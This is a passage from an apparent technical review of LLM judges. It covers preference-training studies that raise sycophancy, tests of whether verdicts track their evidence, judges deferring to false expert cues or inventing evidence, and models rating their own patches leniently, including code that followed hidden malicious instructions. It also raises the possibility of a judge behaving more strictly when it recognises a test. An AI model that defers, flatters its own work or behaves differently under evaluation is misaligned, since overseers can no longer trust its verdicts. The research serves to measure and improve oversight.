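A judge's instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages when trained with rubrics that favoured the values, and on 36.9% when trained with rubrics that favoured their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones had effects in both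 directions. The experiment shows that a judge's bias can carry over to the model trained on its scores, but not how often this happens.

### Agreement learned from neutral pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training can increase sycophancy even when the training pairs don't favour sycophantic responses. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and the version saved after each training stage. Their test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected with one of 11 remarks, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. They scored each model by the share of its correct answers that it changed to wrong ones.

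The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 12% after SFT and 32% after preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO applies the preference loss to the language model itself. It scores a response by taking the log of how much more likely the model has become to write it since preference training began, then multiplying by a constant.

Nearly half of the 260,000 pairs came from delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Nobody compared the individual responses. On the sycophancy test, the large model was sycophantic 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy score of 35%, and swapping the labels produced 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from other pairs of teacher models. The log of the ratio between the two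 teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

The data gave little sign of this. Only 11 conversations in the dataset contained a factual correction by the user, and none was sycophantic. A language model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it. About 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough for the full effect. Six other preference methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase.

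The experiment doesn't fully separate sycophancy from capability. Larger models in these families are often more sycophantic, so a student that learns to prefer the larger teacher's style may pick up the teacher's habits for some other reason. The test also counts only abandoned correct answers, so a model that never changes its answers scores zero. The student that scored 0.6% may simply keep its answers even when they are wrong.

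If judges acquire habits in the same way, a team can't make a judge safe by removing deferential examples from its training data. The team has to test the trained judge and find out which models wrote the data. Blank and colleagues tested only sycophancy towards users, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so there is no direct evidence that leniency transfers similarly, though it is reasonable to suspect that it does.

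### Agreement before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy arises earlier. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. One test challenged correct answers, another measured agreement with users' opinions, and a third measured how readily the model validated people who asked for advice.

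Across these nine combinations of model and test, the SFT version's score was always at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. SFT and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three families. Since the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, they conclude that SFT gives more exposure to sycophancy. This is weaker evidence than the stage-by-stage scores, because preference training learns from the difference within each pair. The chosen responses did score higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which fits the mechanism that Blank and colleagues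 propose. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the SFT data was written by frontier models that had been through preference training themselves, so preferences may still be an indirect cause.

The two studies disagree most clearly about OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues found that during preference training, the rate at which the model gave way when its correct answers were challenged rose from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 60.5% to 63.8%. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last with citations. The SFT version already gave way most of the time under that pressure, so a milder test may be better at showing what a later stage adds.

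The studies all found that Tülu 3's sycophancy on challenged answers fell during its official preference training, which used pairs a GPT judge had selected from the responses of many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced these with delta-learning pairs, sycophancy more than doubled from its SFT level. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the source of the pairs.

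The results of Yang and colleagues imply that using a model version saved before preference training as a prompted judge won't reliably avoid learned agreement. They also give a reason to check another model's verdicts before training a judge on them, since that training is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rewarding verifiably correct answers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its last training stage, which used such rewards.

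### Whether a sycophantic assistant is a lenient judge

No known study has directly tested whether models that give in to users also pass bad work. A direct test would measure both behaviors in the same models, using work whose validity is known, and report separately how often the models pass valid and invalid outputs.

The most closely related study is Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025). They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where another model disagreed. In one condition, a user presented the other model's full argument as a rebuttal. In the second, the original model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one.

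| Model (its own answer was correct) | Accepted the wrong rebuttal | Chose the wrong answer as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |

Across all eight models, the two rates tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Differences in ability could produce that correlation without any shared habit of agreeing, because a weak model will make more mistakes in both conditions. Comparing the two rates within each model is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about four in five wrong rebuttals but made far fewer mistakes as a judge, so many of its concessions came from the conversation and not from an inability to tell the answers apart. GPT-4o mini did worse as a judge. Because the task required a choice between two answers, it couldn't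 test whether a model approves too many answers.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares what seven models said about a person with what they said to that person. The models first evaluated the narrators of 200 posts about personal conflicts, then replied to the same posts as if the narrator were the user. As an evaluator, Llama 3.3 70B judged 87.5% of the narrators to be in the wrong, more than any model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, but it also withheld the largest share of its criticisms, 46.3%, when replying to the narrator as the user. These posts have no correct verdict, so a high rate of criticism is not evidence of accuracy.

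Sycophancy may not be a single trait. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on one benchmark and the least on another. The first benchmark mainly measured agreement about facts, while the second covered social behaviour such as validation. A team choosing a judge should therefore measure its true positive rate and true negative rate on the work it will judge, whatever its sycophancy score.

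Training a model specifically to judge doesn't remove the problem either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including sycophancy. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general assistant, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a purpose-built reward model, were highly susceptible to several.

### Rewarding a judge for finding faults

Training the judge on more invalid outputs, or rewarding it more for catching a fault, could reduce learned agreement but could also make the judge reject outputs that are probably valid. None of the training studies above applies either change to a judge. If the reward for catching a fault is w times the reward for correctly passing a valid output, the judge maximizes its reward by rejecting any output whose chance of being invalid is above 1 / (1 + w). With w at 4, it should reject an output that is 79% likely to be valid.

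This doesn't help with outputs that the judge can't assess. If 7.5% of those are invalid, the best policy is to pass them all when w is below about 12.3 and reject them all when it is above that. Raising the share of invalid outputs in the training data to half has the same effect as setting w to 12.3. The judge then earns as much by rejecting an output it can't assess as by passing it, so it could give either verdict without any better evidence.

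Moving a judge's threshold to catch more faults can cause many more false rejections. Suppose training moves the threshold of the judge in the 1,000-output example until it catches 75% of faults, without improving its discrimination. Under the equal-spread formulas, its TPR falls from 96% to about 66%. It catches 56 of the 75 faults, up from 19, but wrongly rejects about 318 valid outputs, up from 37.

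The drawback would be smaller if training also made the judge better at telling valid claims from invalid ones, but a team needs the rates of both inappropriate agreement and unwarranted objection to tell. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics that favoured the opposites of the chosen values reduced inappropriate agreement to 36.9%, from 37.9% with a neutral rubric. But that measure doesn't count unwarranted objections, so some of the small improvement may have come from the model objecting more to everything.

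## Tests of whether the verdict follows the output

A team can learn what a judge's verdicts depend on by changing one part of its input and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting judges, pairs each change with an expected relation between the old and new verdicts. The table applies this method to the comment on a student's program.

| What the tester does | A judge that assesses | A judge that agrees |
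|---|---|---|
| Swaps a valid comment for an invalid one and keeps the rubric | Changes its verdict to invalid | Passes both |
| Reverses the rubric and keeps the comment | Reverses its verdict | Keeps its verdict |
| Plants a known fault in a copy of a valid comment | Rejects the copy and passes the original | Passes both |
| Withholds the comment | Replies that there is nothing to judge | Gives its usual verdict |
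| Withholds the student's program or the marking rule | Becomes unsure about faults that only the missing material reveals | Gives the same verdict as before |
| Asks whether the comment is invalid instead of valid | Answers Yes to one question and No to the other | Answers Yes to both |

The tester also needs changes that should make no difference, such as new wording, to catch a judge that reacts to any change.

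Withholding the comment is worth testing because some judges reward answers that have no content. The negated question is the easiest test to run because it needs no new outputs or labels, but its results are hard to interpret. Two Yes answers suggest a habit of agreeing and two No answers suggest a habit of disagreeing, but either result could come from trouble with negation. Hasan and colleagues found that models did much worse with "not valid" than with "invalid", so the single word is the better choice. A judge can also answer both questions consistently and still be wrong about every output.

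### Reversing the answer or the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried both reversals on a judge of medical answers. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which clinicians wrote case-specific marking criteria. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and output a verdict on whether the answer met it.

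The researchers first tested how well they could predict the verdict without seeing any answer. They trained a small text classifier on the wording of about 43,000 criteria and the judge's verdicts, keeping a fifth for testing. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the answers. The true figure may be lower. The same table gives a recall of 0.70 to 0.80, and if that is an average over both verdicts, it should equal the balanced accuracy. Even 0.70 would be well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The classifier also beat guessing on a set of criteria for research questions outside medicine. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and contain words such as "fail" and "not".

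This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Even a perfect judge would mark most answers down on criteria that are hard to meet, so the wording of the criteria would help to predict its verdicts too. A classifier trained on clinicians' verdicts would have provided a baseline. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, and ran two paired tests to rule it out.

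In the first test, another model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers for each of 500 conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, and the judge then marked each answer separately. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs.

That figure needs to be compared with chance. A judge that tossed a coin would reverse correctly in 25% of pairs, and the lenient judge from the 1,000-output example would do so in 24% if its two verdicts in each pair were independent.

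| Judge | Reversed correctly | Passed both | Rejected both | Reversed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical answers | 37.7% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| 1,000-output example | 24% | 72% | 1% | 3% |
| Coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Subtracting the wrong reversals from the correct ones gives about 20 points for Qwen, 21 for the example judge and zero for the coin. By this measure, Qwen distinguished the answers about as well as the example judge. But Qwen wasn't lenient, so a general habit of approving can't explain its failures. It passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, and it rejected both answers about as often as it passed both. It probably missed most of the differences or marked the answers on something other than the criterion.

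Some of the failures may not be the judge's fault. Bagaria and colleagues note that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may have contributed, and Mistral-7B, a small model, could easily write a "violating" answer that meets the criterion. The paper also lists a single temperature, 1.0, for all its queries. A model can give different verdicts on identical inputs at that setting, but the paper doesn't report how often this judge did. Still, faulty pairs alone could explain the result only if more than 60% of them remained faulty after a manual check, which is hard to believe.

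The second test kept the conversation and answer the same and used Mistral-7B to reverse the criterion. It covered 1,000 conversations, with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. In nearly all the other cases, the judge failed the answer on both versions of the criterion (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA). It passed only 0.8% of Gemma's answers and 3.1% of LLaMA's on both versions.

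Some of these double rejections could be correct. If a criterion requires a correct starting dose and the reversed version requires an incorrect one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Exactly one version is certain to be met only if the reversed criterion is a strict negation, such as "the answer does not give a correct starting dose", and models handle strict negations badly. Reversing the answer instead of the criterion is therefore the cleaner test.

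Bagaria and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, and they warn that the results may not hold in other fields or for other kinds of rubric. They tested only one small, fairly old judge. But the seven judges compared in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also missed most of the edits that altered quality, so the weakness isn't confined to that model.

### Seeded errors need correct copies beside them

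Seeding an error gives the tester more control than writing a new answer, because only one thing changes and the tester knows where it is. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, seeded errors in recorded runs of agents working in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a dose ten times too high, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check, and 60 control copies with harmless edits such as reordered fields. Six open-weight judges assessed every version separately.

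The main measure is the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of matching originals it flags. This equals TPR + TNR − 1, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. The table gives average results for judges prompted to check each step.

| What the judges saw | Score when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Score when it changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
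|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, with the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, with the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, with the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged about half of the faulty answers and about half of the correct ones, so their flags did not distinguish the two. A tester who counted only the caught errors would have wrongly concluded that the judges could detect half the faults. When a fault left the answer unchanged, no judge could have done better, since the faulty and correct versions looked identical. But the judges did no better when the fault changed the answer, presumably because a wrong laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one without the record.

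Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the score for wrongly reported values by 0.18. The agent's account may have made the false value look better supported. Programs can miss faults too. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. When the judges were combined with a rule-based checker that had the full record, they detected 97% of the seeded errors.

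For each seeded error, a tester has to note whether the judge's input contains the evidence that exposes it. If the evidence is missing, a false pass doesn't show whether the judge would have used it. *SSCBench* (2026) raises the same issue in tests of agents. After someone injects a fault, later tool calls may reveal it in time, too late or never, so two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can mean different things.

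### What a judge must see to find a fault

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied missing evidence more widely by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without the source material. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one stated a price range per square foot.

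Access to the source document affected accuracy much more than the choice of judge did. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, half of them supported by a document, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Without the source article, Gemini flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences in news summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the incorrect sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. Withholding the source can therefore produce more wrong rejections instead of more false passes, and a judge could score better without the source on a test that counts only missed faults.

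If a judge's verdicts hardly change when the source is removed, it probably wasn't using the source. On one set of summaries of long documents, adding the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. But a change in the verdicts doesn't prove that the judge used the source well. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a document that belonged to a different question, it found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no document, but only because it flagged more of everything. Its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. The right document reduced them to 7.5 and raised the share of errors found to 92%.

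Teams often give a judge a correct reference answer in place of the source. This worked well for questions with a single right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, since a correct answer repeats it. For news summaries, the reference alone didn't help (0.552, against 0.565 with neither). Adding it to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged correct sentences that the reference didn't include.

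The judge found nearly as many errors with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, as with the full source (90.8% against 92.7%), but it made slightly more false complaints. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer and barely changed how many errors it found.

Kumar and colleagues then had a generator revise its responses using the judge's reports. The tasks came from IFEval, whose instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as length and format. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision and 70% after one round of reports from a judge that had seen only the responses. When the researchers told the generator to revise but gave it no report, the revised responses met 87%. With the reports, the generator fixed about as many unmet requirements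 as it did without them (90 against 98), but it broke about six times as many that had been met (331 against 56). In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of requirements met fell every round, from 85% to 68%.

Even when the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, a more realistic case than never seeing the task, the pass rate fell by eight points. On factual questions, a judge that saw the question but not the source lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, about the same as telling the generator to revise without a report (74%). When the judges had the relevant material, Claude Haiku 4.5's reports improved the results on all three tasks in the study, but Gemini's lowered the score on arithmetic problems.

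The results that compare verdicts with existing labels are the most reliable. Some others, including the figures for news summaries and for the mismatched document, depend on a second model to decide whether a complaint refers to a marked error. The gain in errors found on one dataset disappeared under a stricter matching rule. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository that outsiders can't check. They do report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the targets they had set.

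### Withholding the rule or the model answer

Some outputs, such as essays, have no source to contradict, so the marking rule and a model answer take its place. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All of them received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The researchers then withheld one document at a time from three of the models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

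They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two markers.

| Markers and what they saw | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Three judges, all documents | 0.77 |
| Three judges, no regulation | 0.57 |
| Three judges, no model answer | 0.47 |
| Three human examiners, all documents | 0.36 |

The drops indicate that the judges' marks depended on both documents. Without the regulation, for example, GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark rose by 0.87 points out of ten. The judges' agreement stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 when the full test was repeated with different random seeds, so their randomness doesn't explain the drops. But 15 answers is a very small sample, so another set could give quite different figures.

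Alpha measures whether the judges agree with each other, and they could agree on the wrong mark. Most of the examiners' disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the regulation doesn't settle. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of ten, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without the three answers, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the judges. None of the 26 judge models consistently took the strict examiner's view, so their higher agreement on the full set partly reflects a shared reading of an open question and isn't evidence that they mark better than the examiners.

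A withholding test is more informative if it compares each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the full input. Park, Deng and colleagues did this in *MM-SCALE* (2026) with six models that rated how morally acceptable an action was, given a description and an image. A separate model labelled the evidence that each explanation relied on. The researchers then removed that evidence and asked for a new rating.

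When the explanation relied on both text and image, removing both changed the rating by at least one point out of five in 64% to 79% of cases. When it relied on the image alone, removing the image often left the rating unchanged. Removing the text changed the rating considerably more often when the explanation relied on the text. Park and colleagues say this measures sensitivity to inputs and doesn't prove what caused a rating. It is still good evidence that a model can cite an image in its explanation and give the same rating when the image is removed.

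### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a judge rejects all 60 seeded errors in a test. If it passes such errors at a rate p, and the verdicts are independent, the chance of seeing no false passes is (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate. Dividing three by the number of errors gives nearly the same answer, 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

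| Seeded errors, none passed | 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One false pass among the 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%. If the 60 errors are of six kinds, with ten of each, the bound for any one kind is 26%. Sixty errors planted in the same few outputs are weaker evidence than 60 in different outputs, because verdicts on errors in the same output are likely to be wrong together.

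Published intervals can understate this uncertainty. When Ghafouri's judges saw the tool calls but not the record system's responses, they missed none of the 12 most dangerous faults, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0%. The interval came from resampling the observed results, which contained no misses, so no resample could contain one either. For any one judge, catching all 12 faults is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 22%. The judges also flagged about 40% of the correct runs in this condition, which makes it easier to catch every fault.

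Small tests are just as weak for comparing judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had models edit 16 agent transcripts so that the agent in each one broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 11 of them, and three other judges each did so on 14. A difference of three transcripts could easily be chance.

The bound also applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If half of a generator's real faults resemble the 60 seeded errors and the judge catches them all, but the other half are of a kind it always passes, then it passes half of all faulty outputs despite its perfect test result. Adding more seeded errors of the first kind would not reveal the problem.

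The team also needs about as many matching correct outputs, to measure wrong rejections with similar precision.

### When the test differs from the real work

Seeded errors are often hard to make realistic. Ghafouri's faults followed fixed recipes, such as multiplying a dose by ten, and 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders were scripted rather than produced by an agent. Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of their 16 rule-breaking transcripts by hand, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. A generator that makes a real mistake often builds the rest of its answer around it, so a crude seeded fault that clashes with the rest of the output is easier to catch. Tests that use such faults will probably underestimate the judge's false-pass rate.

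The best check is to collect natural faults, from failed tests or experts' rejections, and compare the judge's false-pass rate on them with its rate on the seeded faults. If the judge passes a much larger share of the natural faults, the team can't rely on the seeded test. Natural faults aren't a perfect sample either, because the collection includes only those that somebody found, which are likely to be the more obvious ones.

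Withholding material can also create inputs that don't occur in normal use. A judge may become cautious because a section of its prompt is blank, whether or not it would have used the contents. Replacing the missing document with an irrelevant one avoids the blank but introduces a mismatch, and in the study by Kumar and colleagues the mismatch made the judge report more problems. A tester can run both versions and compare the verdicts on both correct and faulty outputs. If the two versions change the verdicts in opposite directions, the judge is probably reacting to the form of the input.

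A judge might also recognise a test and apply a stricter threshold. It could recognise the test from seeded faults that all follow one pattern, or from a prompt that mentions an evaluation. There seems to be no published measurement of how often judges do this. A team can check for it by giving the judge the same valid outputs in the test and in the ordinary system, without marking which is which. If the judge rejects more of them in the test, its measured success at catching seeded faults is probably inflated. This comparison won't detect a judge that recognises the seeded faults themselves, which is another reason to include natural ones.

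## When a judge defers to an earlier verdict

A judge's input often includes an earlier opinion of the output. A human reviewer may have left a comment, a cheaper model may have labelled the work a likely failure, and a coding agent usually finishes by claiming that it succeeded. When a generator revises rejected work, the judge may see the previous version's score. Any of these is a cue if it suggests a verdict without giving evidence for it.

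Seeing an earlier low score can lead a judge to give a lower score itself. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. The share of passes fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B. A closer look at a few cases suggested that the presence of a low score mattered much more than its exact value. A revision loop that shows the judge old scores may therefore penalise work for having failed before, even if the generator has since fixed it.

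### False notes and judges with tools

Brown and colleagues tested whether a judge that can check the work itself still defers to an earlier verdict. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. (The paper has Opus 4.6 in two places, but 4.7 in its methods, results tables and model settings.) Each judge received the full record of an agent's attempt at a task and tools for inspecting the result. The roughly 980 attempts came from five datasets covering databases, file organisation, web research, terminal commands and software repair. Each dataset had its own checks for whether an attempt had succeeded.

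Each judge first assessed every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then ran the judge three more times with a cue, a sentence added to its instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite verdict. A harmful flip is a correct verdict that became wrong under the cue, and a helpful flip is a wrong verdict that became correct.

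| Judge | Accuracy without a cue | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy if every correct verdict meets a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 47.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 50.5% |

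According to the paper's summary, a cue overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus's average when each dataset counts equally. Across pairs of judge and dataset, the rate ranged from 3% (Sonnet on software repair) to 77% (Qwen on databases, but only 36 of 47 verdicts). Opus was the most accurate judge without a cue and the least accurate when it was given a false cue on every item it had judged correctly, so a judge's accuracy without a cue may be a poor predictor of how easily it defers.

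All four judges changed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones. If they had simply followed the cue, the two rates would have been equal, so the evidence still had some influence. Wrong verdicts may also have been less stable. Some of them would probably have changed in three more runs without a cue, but the paper doesn't report how many. Harmful flips still outnumbered helpful ones for every judge except Sonnet, because most of the original verdicts were correct.

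The wording of the cue mattered a lot. A hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of fault a failed attempt contained and was then given a cue. Sonnet added 80% of the kinds it had left unmarked when the cue cited a domain expert, 62% when the cue named no source and 38% when it cited an earlier language-model judge. When the cue cited an automated checker, Sonnet added 62% if the wording was "definitely" and 22% if it was "possibly". Asking the judge to check for the faults had much less effect than asserting that they were there.

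### How the judges gave way

Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to sort the harmful flips into three types. The panel compared each run with the same judge's run without a cue.

- In over-trust, the judge does the same checks and reaches the correct conclusion, then changes its verdict to match the cue. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, called a few of the placements debatable and scored the work 45%.
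- In hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to justify the change. One task required three distinct, non-empty text-editing macros, and the judge marked the work down because two of them weren't "meaningful".
- In under-investigation, the judge stops at the first sign that the cue is right. An agent that was supposed to analyse about 300,000 employees had made up a table of 12. Without a cue, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100. When told that the work was complete, it never queried those tables and gave a score of 95.

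Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. The two open-weight judges had more of the other types. These shares include flips on qualities such as the agent's reasoning, which had no independent ground truth, and Opus was on the panel that labelled the flips. A human check gives the panel's labels some support. Three people independently labelled 97 harmful flips on task success, and by majority they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel had labelled 26 of the 97 as hallucination, compared with nine by the human majority, so the panel probably overstates how often judges invent things.

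The Claude judges flipped more often when they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet), while GPT-OSS (−0.27) and Qwen (−0.12) flipped less often. The judges chose how long to investigate, so these correlations don't show that extra checking caused or prevented flips. Difficult tasks may lead to both longer investigations and more doubt, and a judge that finds the cue at odds with the evidence may spend extra turns trying to reconcile them. But if over-trust is the main problem, telling the judge to investigate further is unlikely to help, since it usually has the right evidence already.

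### Cues towards failure and cues towards success

On four of the five datasets, cues claiming failure did more damage than cues claiming success. This is the opposite of what would happen if deference were just another form of leniency.

| Dataset | Correct passes overturned by a cue claiming failure | Correct rejections overturned by a cue claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
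| File organisation | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal commands | 28% | 5% |
| Software repair | 21% | 36% |

Software repair may be an exception because its attempts often came with passing tests, which are hard to dismiss. Brown and colleagues also suggest that the judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training. When the benchmark is excluded, all four judges deferred more often to claims of failure.

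A simple shift in a lenient judge's threshold would produce a different pattern. Such a judge has a low threshold, and many of the outputs it rejects fall just below it, so lowering the threshold further should overturn most of its correct rejections. For the judge in the 1,000-output example, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation would overturn 81% of the correct rejections, while raising it by the same amount would overturn 19% of the correct passes. Either the judges here weren't lenient when they had no cue, or they gave more weight to claims of failure than to claims of success.

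Deference and leniency are therefore different faults, and a team has to test for them separately. A stricter threshold would reduce false passes caused by leniency, but it could worsen the wrong rejections that Brown and colleagues found to be more common under cues. A test with only false claims of success would also miss most of the errors that cues caused on these four datasets.

### Judging one's own work

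Judges can also be influenced by what they did earlier in the conversation. For example, a coding agent may write a patch (a change to existing code) and then have to say whether it is good enough to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings given this way with ratings of the same work in a fresh conversation. In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and the projects' own tests established which patches worked. In a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working from failed patches almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in its next turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

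Ratings of failed patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the judges became worse at telling them apart. In one setting, presenting code as the judges' own earlier work made them five times as likely to approve it when it followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. More reasoning didn't consistently help. The effect appeared in all ten models that Khullar and colleagues studied, though not in every task.

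Telling the judge that it had written the code made little difference. The effect came from the structure of the conversation. In the coding tests, it was much weaker when another model had written the work in the judge's earlier turn. A team that tests its judge on a stored set of other models' outputs could therefore miss the problem. To detect it, the team needs to have the judge generate some of the test outputs itself, then rate them both in the same conversation and in a fresh one.

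### What earlier checks do to the next one

To save money, teams often run many items through one conversation, so the judge sees its own verdicts on the earlier ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on code, forum comments and meals after a history of verdicts that were 90% Yes or 90% No. The history moved the judges towards the more common verdict by about five percentage points on average. Histories that were mostly No had about one and a half times the effect of those that were mostly Yes, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Verdicts moved about twice as much on items the model had been uncertain about as on the rest. The size of the average effect is somewhat doubtful because 7% of the responses were unreadable, and the effect would nearly disappear under the least favourable assumption about them.

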